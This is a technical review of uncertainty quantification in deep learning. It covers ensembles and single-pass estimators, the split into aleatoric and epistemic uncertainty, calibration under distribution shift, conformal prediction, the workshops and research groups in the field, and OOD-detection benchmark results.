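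A deep ensemble is the most direct option and uses the most compute. Developers train $M$ separate networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities, which takes $M$ training runs and $M$ passes per input. A shallow ensemble avoids most of that compute by giving a single network $M$ output layers on a shared body, but the layers' predictions can probably differ less because they use the same features.

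The extra computation did little to help separate wrong answers from right ones on uncorrupted ImageNet photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC on this task. Few methods beat the ordinary network when each model could abstain on its most uncertain inputs.

### Estimates from a single pass

Several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through one network. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) measures how close an input's features are to learned class centres. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) estimates how dense the training data are around the input in feature space, much as the Mahalanobis detector does. SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from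 the training data.

All of these depend on the features preserving distance. If a network maps an aeroplane to almost the same features as a cat, no output layer can detect that the aeroplane is new. SNGP and DDU therefore use spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. In networks whose layers add to their input rather than replace it, this also helps keep different inputs apart. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues added spectral normalisation to eight neural-network methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). For the four that estimate epistemic uncertainty from one network's features, the correlation with the true value rose by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions.

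Evidential deep learning trains a network to output one positive number per class that works like a count of evidence. The outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both imply a 50% chance of a cat, but the first represents strong evidence for an even split and the second almost no evidence. On ImageNet, evidential methods were the best at predicting which answers were wrong, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy.

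| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus a fit of one number | 1 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 1, with about twice as many numbers to learn | $M$ |
| Laplace, last layer | 1, plus a measurement of curvature | 1, plus repeats of the last layer |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $M$ |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ |
| Shallow ensemble | 1 | 1, with $M$ output layers |
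| DUQ, DDU, SNGP, evidential | 1 | 1 |

### Splitting the total in two

An average of several predictions can be uncertain because the predictions conflict or because each one rates the classes as about equally likely, and the average alone does not show which. If one member of an ensemble gives a picture the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for cat and dog and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if both had found the picture ambiguous and given (0.5, 0.5).

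The usual way to separate the cases uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For $M$ predictions with average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

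The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much learning which member was right would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It is zero when all members assign the same probabilities to the labels.

| Two members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
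| (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.036 |

In the first row, each member's entropy is 0.325 nats, and the remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between members. A developer could take that disagreement as a reason to collect more pictures like this one, but for the second row more pictures would probably not help. High epistemic uncertainty is also often used as a sign that an input is OOD.

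### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

The formula always gives two numbers that add up to the total, but researchers disagree about whether they measure different things. If they did, some images should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and others the reverse. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the formula to 12 methods that produce several predictions per input. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two numbers was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. The two can also be strongly correlated in wildfire forecasting, where *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of up to 0.91.

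Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is legitimate, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous pictures and a model should therefore know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of 0.45 or less, and they attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas. The correlation fell to 0.15 when they used the Mahalanobis distance as the epistemic measure and an ordinary network's uncertainty as the aleatoric one. That pairing looks promising, but they had tuned the Mahalanobis detector on the same kind and strength of image corruption that they used to test it. Its lead over the other methods vanished when the corruption was one step stronger.

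Part of the problem may come from the mathematics of the decomposition. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic values. In the last row of the table above, one member is certain of "cat" and the other gives it 90%. The aleatoric part is over four times the epistemic part, and no other pair of predictions over two classes could reach the same total with a larger epistemic share. The restriction applies when the aleatoric value is at most $\log(2)/N$ for $N$ members, which is 0.139 nats for five. Confident networks produce many values in that range. When the team trained networks of about 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the total fell to roughly 20% for the largest, even though the larger networks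 were better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Adding ensemble members raised the share. Christensen and colleagues have proved the exact boundary only for two classes, and they say the restriction is not the sole cause of the decline.

Adding members to an ensemble does not remove a mistake they all share. Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is curved and every member fits a straight line. With enough data, the members learn almost the same wrong line, so they hardly disagree, and the formula counts their errors as noise. In the position paper *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that this bias generally makes estimates of aleatoric uncertainty too high and estimates of epistemic uncertainty too low.

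*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) argues that a model cannot learn to report its epistemic uncertainty from data with one label per input unless it assumes something about how the data arise. With two independent labels for each input, it can learn to predict the second label from the first. The two ensembles above show why this helps. If the members disagree, (0.9, 0.1) against (0.1, 0.9), learning that one person labelled the picture "cat" makes the first member more credible and raises the probability that the next person will also say "cat" from 50% to 82%. If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the probability stays at 50%. However, most datasets have only one label per input.

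Even perfect estimates would not settle the disagreement over definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, consider a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one giving a label a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible. A third definition, based on how much training data lies near the input, gives no fixed answer. People can similarly disagree about the straight line's error, which is irreducible if only straight lines are considered and reducible if curves are allowed. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, add missing data, measurement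 errors and changes in the world after training, and conclude that the sources of uncertainty do not always divide into two kinds.

The most direct test so far found somewhat milder problems. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, kept the inputs of 13 real tables of data but generated the target values from known families of functions with known noise. This let them calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be about each input and compare 17 methods with that. True aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42. A deep ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, so on this measure they were not excessively entangled, although those of a tree-based method, NGBoost-NIG, reached 1.00. Epistemic estimates were still weak, with correlations with the true values ranging from 0.16 to 0.69, against 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric estimates. Every method tracked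 the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the total epistemic error, which includes the model's own bias. These tests all involved predicting quantities, so they don't overturn the results for image classifiers.

Others have tried to build the separation into the model. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and trains the epistemic one on reducible error and the aleatoric one on persistent disagreement about labels. It reports much lower correlations between the two on five benchmarks. But low correlation is not enough, because in the tests by Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess entanglement were not generally the most accurate. Training history may also matter. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained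 model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Until someone has checked the split for a particular model and task, it seems safer to treat the two estimates as overlapping scores than as a diagnosis of why the model is uncertain.

### Calibration when the data change

Many users need only a model's total uncertainty, provided that the estimate stays reliable when conditions change. In the classic 2019 test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained models on images, text and advertising clicks, then tested them on increasingly altered data, such as photographs with more and more blur or noise. They compared ordinary networks with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles. Every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data but lost much of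 its advantage on shifted data, because it had been fitted only to familiar data. Deep ensembles held up best on most measures, and about five networks per ensemble seemed to be enough.

Later results are more encouraging for large image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found in 2021 that calibration decayed less under shift in the newest architectures than in earlier ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on ImageNet, uncertainty estimates separated right from wrong answers almost as well on badly corrupted images as on clean ones, even as accuracy fell below 25%. Calibration error also stayed fairly stable on ImageNet, although they show this only for the mildest of five levels of corruption. On CIFAR-10, both measures got worse as corruption increased. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's variety may explain the difference. If so, a medical or industrial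 model trained on a narrow set of images may behave more like the CIFAR-10 models. The methods' rankings also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of 13 tasks, so a small benchmark is a poor guide for choosing a method.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set misses the right one. In its usual form, split conformal prediction, developers hold back some labelled calibration data that the model has not trained on. For each calibration example they compute a score for how badly the model fits the true label, for instance one minus the probability it gave that label. They sort the $n$ scores and, for a target error rate $\alpha$, take as the cut-off the $k$-th smallest, where

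$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 scores and a 10% error target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included, so a picture with probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for rabbit gets the set {cat, dog}.

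The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The 90% guarantee follows from a counting argument. The score of the new input's true label brings the total to 100 scores. If the new example is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds regardless of the model's quality, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The method needs no extra training runs, and its only extra forward passes are those for the calibration data. It works with an ensemble or a single network.

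The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new inputs. With only 99 scores, the coverage of one system has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a developer could easily end up with 87% or 93%. More calibration data narrows that range.

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally probable in any order. This is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution, but a new scanner can still violate it, and so does showing a pet classifier an aeroplane. If the classifier gives the aeroplane a 95% probability of being a cat, the prediction set is {cat}. The set looks precise because it contains only one label, but it is wrong, as any set of pets would be.

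Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for a particular group. If 900 of 1,000 pictures show cats and 100 show rabbits, sets that contain the right answer for 95% of the cats can miss 55 of the rabbits and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating each group separately solves this for groups that developers can define in advance and have enough data for. With a 10% error target, a group needs at least nine calibration examples to get a usable cut-off, and far more to get a stable one. Extending the guarantee to every individual input requires either further assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

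Two extensions deal with shifted data. Weighted conformal prediction covers covariate shift. If photographs taken at night made up 10% of the calibration data and make up 50% of new uploads, each night-time score counts five times as much as before and each daytime score a little over half as much. The developer has to know or estimate those ratios, and no weight can help with a kind of picture that the calibration data lack entirely. Adaptive conformal inference instead corrects itself over time. After each prediction, it compares the set with the true label and adjusts its working error rate:

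$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the data keep changing. But the method needs the true label soon after each prediction, and it promises nothing about any single week.

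### Measuring one thing and claiming another

A method can work as designed and still measure something other than what its user wants to measure. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, call this construct drift. In one of their main examples, chemists who predict molecular properties often report the variance across a deep ensemble as "epistemic uncertainty", although researchers rarely test whether it has the calibration or the Bayesian meaning that the name suggests. In another, from physics, an instrument's calibration error is a systematic bias, but machine-learning models often treat it as random noise, which would wrongly imply that it averages out.

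Conformal prediction can be misused in the same way. Trivedi and Nord describe clinical models whose sets have the promised coverage across all patients but don't show why uncertainty is larger for some, such as those with kidney disease. The coverage guarantee is valid, but the method doesn't compute the cause of the uncertainty, so a doctor who reads a wide set as evidence about that cause is misreading it. Conformal prediction also cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

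The name of the "aleatoric" term in the entropy formula is also misleading. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that the term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate when data are limited. It also argues that the choice of measure should depend on the decision being made. Someone who has to give a single number and is scored by squared error should measure uncertainty by variance, while someone who has to give probabilities and is scored by a logarithmic penalty should use entropy.

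Trivedi and Nord recommend that researchers state four things alongside any uncertainty figure: what quantity it concerns, what decision it is for, which method produced it, and what justifies reading it that way. They give examples of construct drift but no count, so it is unclear how common it is. Still, the advice takes little effort to follow, and a researcher who followed it would not present the pet classifier's temperature-scaled 74% as evidence that the picture shows a pet.

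## Who does this research, and where do they meet?

Separate research communities developed conformal prediction, Bayesian neural networks and OOD detectors, and they still hold many of their meetings separately. Most of these meetings are workshops, usually one-day events attached to a large conference, where people often present unfinished work. Workshop programmes are a fair record of each community's interests in a given year, although they list speakers but not attendees.

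### Where the researchers came from

Conformal prediction, the most statistical of the three, began at Royal Holloway, University of London. Its founders set out the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Two of them, Vladimir Vovk and Alexander Gammerman, still had new work in the 2025 proceedings of the subject's annual symposium. Papadopoulos, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Preface* to those proceedings.

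The Bayesian work goes back to the 1990s, when Radford Neal, David MacKay and others developed ways to reason about a neural network's confidence. Their methods gave excellent results on many tasks of the time but did not scale to large datasets, and researchers forgot them. Newer techniques had made the ideas attractive again by 2016, when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held its first *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop. This history comes from the workshop's organisers.

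Open-set recognition and OOD detection developed mostly in computer vision, which is why so many of the examples in the literature are photographs. Miyai and colleagues begin their survey with a typical concern, that a self-driving car should alert the driver and hand over control when it encounters an unfamiliar scene.

AI safety researchers also work on these problems, as part of a broader agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems. One of its examples was a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, could be dangerous on a factory floor. A robot that recognised the floor as unfamiliar could slow down or ask for help. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made monitoring one of four main problems and included anomaly detection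 and calibration in it. Its first author, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-written the 2016 paper on the softmax baseline, the standard detection method.

### Leading groups and their funding

A fairly small number of people appear repeatedly in papers and workshop programmes. Yarin Gal of Oxford, who developed Monte Carlo dropout with Zoubin Ghahramani, helped organise the Bayesian workshop in 2019 and 2021 and was an invited speaker at a workshop on uncertainty in 2026. Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison co-wrote the papers on the energy score, nearest-neighbour detection and LogitNorm, as well as the survey by Miyai and colleagues. The survey's other contributors include researchers at the University of Tokyo, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Duke University.

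Google was probably the most prominent company in the field's early years. Its researchers Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek co-wrote the 2019 test of uncertainty under shift and later organised workshops on the subject. Staff from NVIDIA and valeo.ai, the research laboratory of a car-parts maker, help organise current meetings.

Miyai and colleagues acknowledge support from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a government funder, and companies presumably funded some of the field's research by paying researchers' salaries. Nobody seems to have published a total, so it is unclear whether more of the money came from public grants or from companies.

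### The workshops of 2016 to 2022

NeurIPS's *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop ran every year from 2016 to at least 2021. Six of its seven organisers in 2019 organised it again in 2021. In 2020 it was held as online meetups on a platform resembling a video game, where visitors moved avatars between posters. A blog post, *neurips bdl speedrun* (2020), describes getting through all 71 posters in two and a quarter hours.

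A parallel series of workshops paid more attention to unfamiliar inputs. A forerunner in 2018 invited papers on calibration, separating forms of uncertainty, and robustness to shift. The *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop (UDL) followed in 2019 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main conferences. Its organisers aimed to make models robust to changed inputs, partly by detecting OOD examples; to estimate and calibrate confidence; to resist deliberate attacks and common kinds of image corruption; and to study applications such as driving and medical imaging. The 2020 announcement added benchmark datasets and test protocols to the list. The announcements from 2019 to 2021 all use the same example, a network that reads handwritten digits and gives confident answers when shown cats.

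Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks, Li and Snoek organised ICML's 2021 workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* with Silvia Chiappa, Sebastian Nowozin and Thomas Dietterich. It brought together researchers working on Bayesian networks, OOD detection and conformal prediction. The programme also included a good deal of criticism of the field's own methods, in posters such as "No True State-of-the-Art? OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets" and "Deep Ensemble Uncertainty Fails as Network Width Increases". One invited speaker, Alec Radford, talked about robustness and CLIP.

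Conformal prediction had its own ICML workshop, Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification. "Distribution-free" means that a guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. The workshop's accepted papers for 2022 include work on malware, mammograms and time series, and a few OOD detectors, including LogitNorm, so the research communities already overlapped, at least at workshops.

### Which meetings still run

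COPA, the Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications, is the oldest surviving series and does not depend on a larger conference. Its fourteenth edition, in 2025, had 36 full papers and 13 extended abstracts. In their preface to a journal collection, Carlsson, Cherubin and Nguyen (2026) write that the community has outgrown these European meetings, now spans all continents and publishes regularly at the top machine-learning conferences. They are describing their own field, but the ICML programmes support the last claim.

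UNSURE (Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging) is a workshop at MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. On its website, the organisers argue that research has mostly improved accuracy and has largely lacked systematic ways to ensure safety, even as companies put models into clinics. The workshop's seventh edition took place in 2025, according to dblp's *UNSURE@MICCAI 2025* (2026). The 2026 programme of UQinMIA, a tutorial for people new to uncertainty quantification, combined it with UNSURE and a workshop on interpretability in one day. The programme included separate lessons on OOD analysis and conformal prediction.

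In computer vision, the UNCV (Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision) workshop reached its fifth edition in 2026. Its scope has become very wide. The call for papers (Pilzer, 2026) lists 16 topics, including hallucination, video generation and 3D scenes, and one topic combines OOD detection with failure prediction and distribution shift. Detection is more central to VAND (Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection), whose fourth edition, at CVPR, included a paper on OOD detection in continuous data streams (*Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection*, 2026). Another workshop, *2COOOL* (2025), focused on road hazards missing from the labels of driving datasets.

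The OOD-CV workshops covered making models work on unfamiliar images at least as much as flagging those images. The 2022 workshop at ECCV, a European computer-vision conference, had three competitions: generalising to OOD images, open-set recognition, and sorting images into known and new categories. Generalisation was the only one of these topics in the title of the third workshop, in 2024, and there seems to have been no later one.

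Researchers who work on language meet at the UncertaiNLP workshop, whose third edition is due at the end of October 2026. Its call, *The 3rd Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP @ EMNLP 2026* (2026), covers calibration, conformal prediction, ambiguity and hallucination detection, but does not mention OOD detection by name. Entrants in the workshop's shared task must find made-up passages in text that vision-and-language models write about images in four languages.

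| Series | Host | Dates in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | Independent | 10–12 September 2025; 2–4 September 2026 |
| UNSURE | MICCAI | 27 September 2025; 27 September 2026 |
| UNCV | CVPR, ECCV | 11 June 2025; 8 September 2026 |
| VAND | CVPR | June 2026 |
| 2COOOL | ICCV | 19 October 2025 |
| UncertaiNLP | EMNLP | 29 October 2026 |
| Epistemic Intelligence | EurIPS, ICML | December 2025; July 2026 |
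| OOD-CV | ECCV | Apparently none since 2024 |
| Bayesian Deep Learning | NeurIPS | Unconfirmed since 2021 |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML | Not on the ICML 2026 list |
| Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification | ICML | Not on the ICML 2026 list |

Some Bayesian researchers have been reconsidering their programme. They met in 2024 for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, and a group gathered again for five days in October 2025 at MBZUAI's *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* (2025). The organisers still saw a need for Bayesian research because large models often cannot give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty.

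Newer interest is visible in the ICML 2026 workshop list, where two titles are plainly about uncertainty and none names OOD detection. Neu and Paquette (2026), the workshop chairs, write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44.

One of the two is ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), about systems in which language models use tools and call other models over many steps. Its organisers wanted to apply conformal prediction and related statistical methods to decisions such as when an agent should stop or abstain. Three of the six organisers and two of the six invited speakers had papers at the distribution-free workshop in 2022, so this is largely the conformal prediction community taking up a new subject. The other, ICML's *The 2nd Workshop on Epistemic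 Intelligence in Machine Learning*, is about how systems can recognise the limits of their knowledge when they face "unknown unknowns", which is close to the older problem of OOD detection.

Only two titles out of 44 is weak evidence of decline, because the chairs turned down more than four in five proposals. About 70 passed the first round, and the chairs thought all of them would have made great workshops. They also chose for variety of subject. At least 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, so an organiser interested in uncertainty had good reason to write about agents.

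### Subfields that merged or went quiet

The best evidence of how the research has moved comes from a 2025 journal survey by Miyai and colleagues. In leading venues up to June 2024, they found no open-set papers built on models such as CLIP. They also counted the papers that applied such models to related tasks.

| Task | Papers | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | 13 | Very active |
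| Sensory anomaly detection | 6 | Very active |
| Semantic anomaly and novelty detection | 2 | Inactive |
| Outlier detection | 1 | Inactive |
| Open-set recognition | 0 | Absorbed into OOD detection |

One paper, on a general-purpose anomaly detector, appears in both anomaly rows, so the semantic task had only a single paper of its own.

Each task faded for a different reason. Open-set recognition merged into OOD detection when OOD researchers adopted its single-dataset tests, which were harder than their own. Semantic anomaly detection with one familiar class had little room to improve, because scores on the usual datasets had already reached about 99%. With several familiar classes, the usual approach treats them all as "normal", which makes no use of CLIP's ability to tell classes apart. Outlier detection had been useful for cleaning large, messy collections of training images, but CLIP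 needs so few examples that there is less to clean.

These numbers are small and cover only image research that used the new models. A community that kept working without CLIP would appear inactive in this count. Miyai and colleagues say that the fields with little activity have not ended and that harder datasets could revive semantic anomaly detection. The finding is stronger for open-set recognition, because work on that subject clearly continued under the name of OOD detection.

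### What earns attention, and who takes part

The semantic case suggests that benchmarks influence which problems the field works on. Interest fell when scores on a few standard datasets approached their ceiling, although a method that scores well on them may still fail in a factory or a hospital. Researchers usually get a new method published by showing that it beats earlier ones on a shared benchmark, and workshops reinforce this with competitions. At the Bayesian workshop in 2021, one poster presented a method that, according to its summary, was then top of a NeurIPS contest.

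The organisers of that year's *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop wrote that the field faced an "evaluation crisis", because most papers tested uncertainty only on CIFAR and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ignored what real applications need. So they invited speakers who used the methods to avoid spacecraft collisions and to run particle accelerators, and worked with a competition built on real-world shifts. Gupta, Mishra and Edelen reported in a poster on the X-ray laser at the Linac Coherent Light Source in California that a Bayesian network captured the general trend of the data, but was sensitive to outliers and needed much more computation than a network that predicts quantiles directly.

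The 2026 paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* makes a similar complaint about language models. It argues that most uncertainty research still deals with single questions and answers, although companies increasingly deploy models as agents that carry out long tasks. The two ICML workshops of 2026 may help to correct this, but research again seems to be lagging behind use.

Companies take part mostly through their research staff. Three of UNCV's nine organisers in 2026 work for NVIDIA or valeo.ai. All six organisers of the ICML workshop on agentic systems are academics, and its only invited speaker from a company, Adam Fisch, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. A speaker from Qualcomm's AI research arm gave a keynote at COPA in 2025. People who run a deployed product and decide what happens when an alarm goes off are much harder to find on these programmes. They may attend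 without speaking, and their employers may not let them describe what they do.

COPA has "applications" in its title, but Papadopoulos and colleagues placed only five of the 36 full papers under that heading in 2025. Their subjects included lung nodules, runway detection and drug discovery. The count somewhat understates the practical work, since a paper on the satellite-positioning traces of rental e-scooters was listed under anomaly detection and an extended abstract dealt with railway signals. The 2026 symposium met on the premises of Mölnlycke Health Care, a Swedish medical-products company. In the call for papers, Hallberg (2025) presented the location as an opportunity to connect theory with practice.

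Medicine has done the most to involve people from outside research. The programme of *Medical Video AI Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a workshop planned for April, included a speaker from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and the president of a company that makes them. Such meetings are still unusual enough that their organisers advertise the mix of speakers.

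Newcomers also have trouble choosing among the methods. Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf's *Navigating the Unknown* (2025), a workshop planned for January 2026 at a German research centre, was to include talks by people who use uncertainty methods in industry. Participants would also build a decision tree to help researchers pick a method that suits their problem.

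## How well do detectors perform, and how far can the benchmarks be trusted?

Tests of OOD detectors usually take familiar images from one public dataset and unfamiliar images from others. Papers long differed in which datasets they used and how they tuned their methods, so their results were hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods in the same way. The best methods were far better than the 2016 softmax baseline when the unfamiliar images were easy to spot, but only slightly better when they were hard to spot.

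### How a standard test works

The largest test in OpenOOD v1.5 uses the 1,000-class version of ImageNet as its familiar data. The classifier trains on 1.2 million images, and another 45,000 are familiar test images. The unfamiliar images come from five datasets, none of which should contain any of the 1,000 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 computes each detector's AUROC on each unfamiliar dataset and averages the results within a near group and a far group. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The far group contains wildlife photographs, textures and a varied set called OpenImage-O.

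ImageNet's classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues could not easily say which datasets resembled them, so they sorted the unfamiliar datasets by detector performance, labeling those with worse results "near" and the others "far". Low scores on ImageNet's near datasets are therefore partly a matter of definition, and they don't prove that resemblance to familiar classes caused the difficulty. The CIFAR-10 groups do reflect content, with pictures of other objects classed as near and digits, textures and scenes as far.

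OpenOOD v1.5 also has stricter rules for tuning. In their original papers, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned using samples from the same unfamiliar datasets they were tested on. The benchmark sets aside separate unfamiliar images for tuning, and their classes must not appear in the test. The same rule applies to outliers used in training, although the first version of OpenOOD broke it.

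### Results on photographs

The table lists AUROC figures from OpenOOD v1.5 for several detectors. ReAct and ASH are newer methods that alter a network's features before computing a score from them. ReAct clips unusually large values, and ASH removes some values and rescales the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
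| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH improved on the softmax baseline's AUROC by more than 0.10 on far ImageNet images but by only 0.02 on near ones, where it ranked about 22 of every 100 random pairs of in-distribution and near images in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues report ImageNet results for 18 other detectors that work on an already trained classifier. Fourteen beat the baseline on far images, but only six did on near images. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, only temperature scaling beat the baseline on near images, by 0.837 to 0.833.

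Outlier exposure did better on small datasets, with near scores of 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on CIFAR-100, where the baseline scored 0.803. On the 200-class ImageNet test, its near score was only 0.015 above the baseline, and its far score was slightly below it. It has no result for the full ImageNet because training outliers that don't overlap with the test images are hard to find.

Later gains on near images have also been modest. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) cites published ImageNet results of up to 0.814 for near images and 0.965 for far ones. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.822 on near images by combining ASH with AugMix, a training technique that distorts and blends copies of each image.

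### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

Some of the errors in these scores come from the test sets. *In or Out?*, the 2023 critique that introduced NINCO, found familiar objects in datasets used as unfamiliar data for ImageNet classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues explain that an "unfamiliar" class may overlap with a familiar one, as hayfield does with hay, or a familiar object may appear by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

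Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 images as unfamiliar, but 100 of them show familiar objects. A perfect detector would rate the other 900 as more unfamiliar than any familiar image, but would have no reason to separate the 100 from the other familiar images. Its AUROC would be about 0.95 and its FPR95 about 9.5%, even though it made no mistakes. A worse detector could raise its score by wrongly flagging some of the 100 as unfamiliar.

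NINCO avoids most of this contamination, but it has only 64 classes, with about 92 images in each. A later dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Its images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers often use to pretrain networks, so a pretrained model may already have seen similar pictures. Krumpl and colleagues warn that this can inflate scores. Contamination tends to lower them, so adjusting every result in the same direction can't correct for both problems.

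### New classes or new cameras?

A detector can also score well by picking up on something other than the subject of a picture. If all the pet photographs came from one camera and all the aeroplanes from another, it could separate them by recognising the camera. ImageNet-OOD addresses this mixture of semantic and covariate shift by taking its new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet belongs to, so the pictures should differ more in subject than in style. Zhang and colleagues similarly use CIFAR-100 as a near dataset for CIFAR-10, since both come from the same source, and leave out two popular datasets whose images had obvious artefacts.

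*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical-image classifiers. One tells dividing cells from lookalikes on tissue slides, another identifies instruments in gallbladder surgery, and the third tells brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. The 14 datasets also include images of other tumour types and robotic instruments, and scans of stroke patients.

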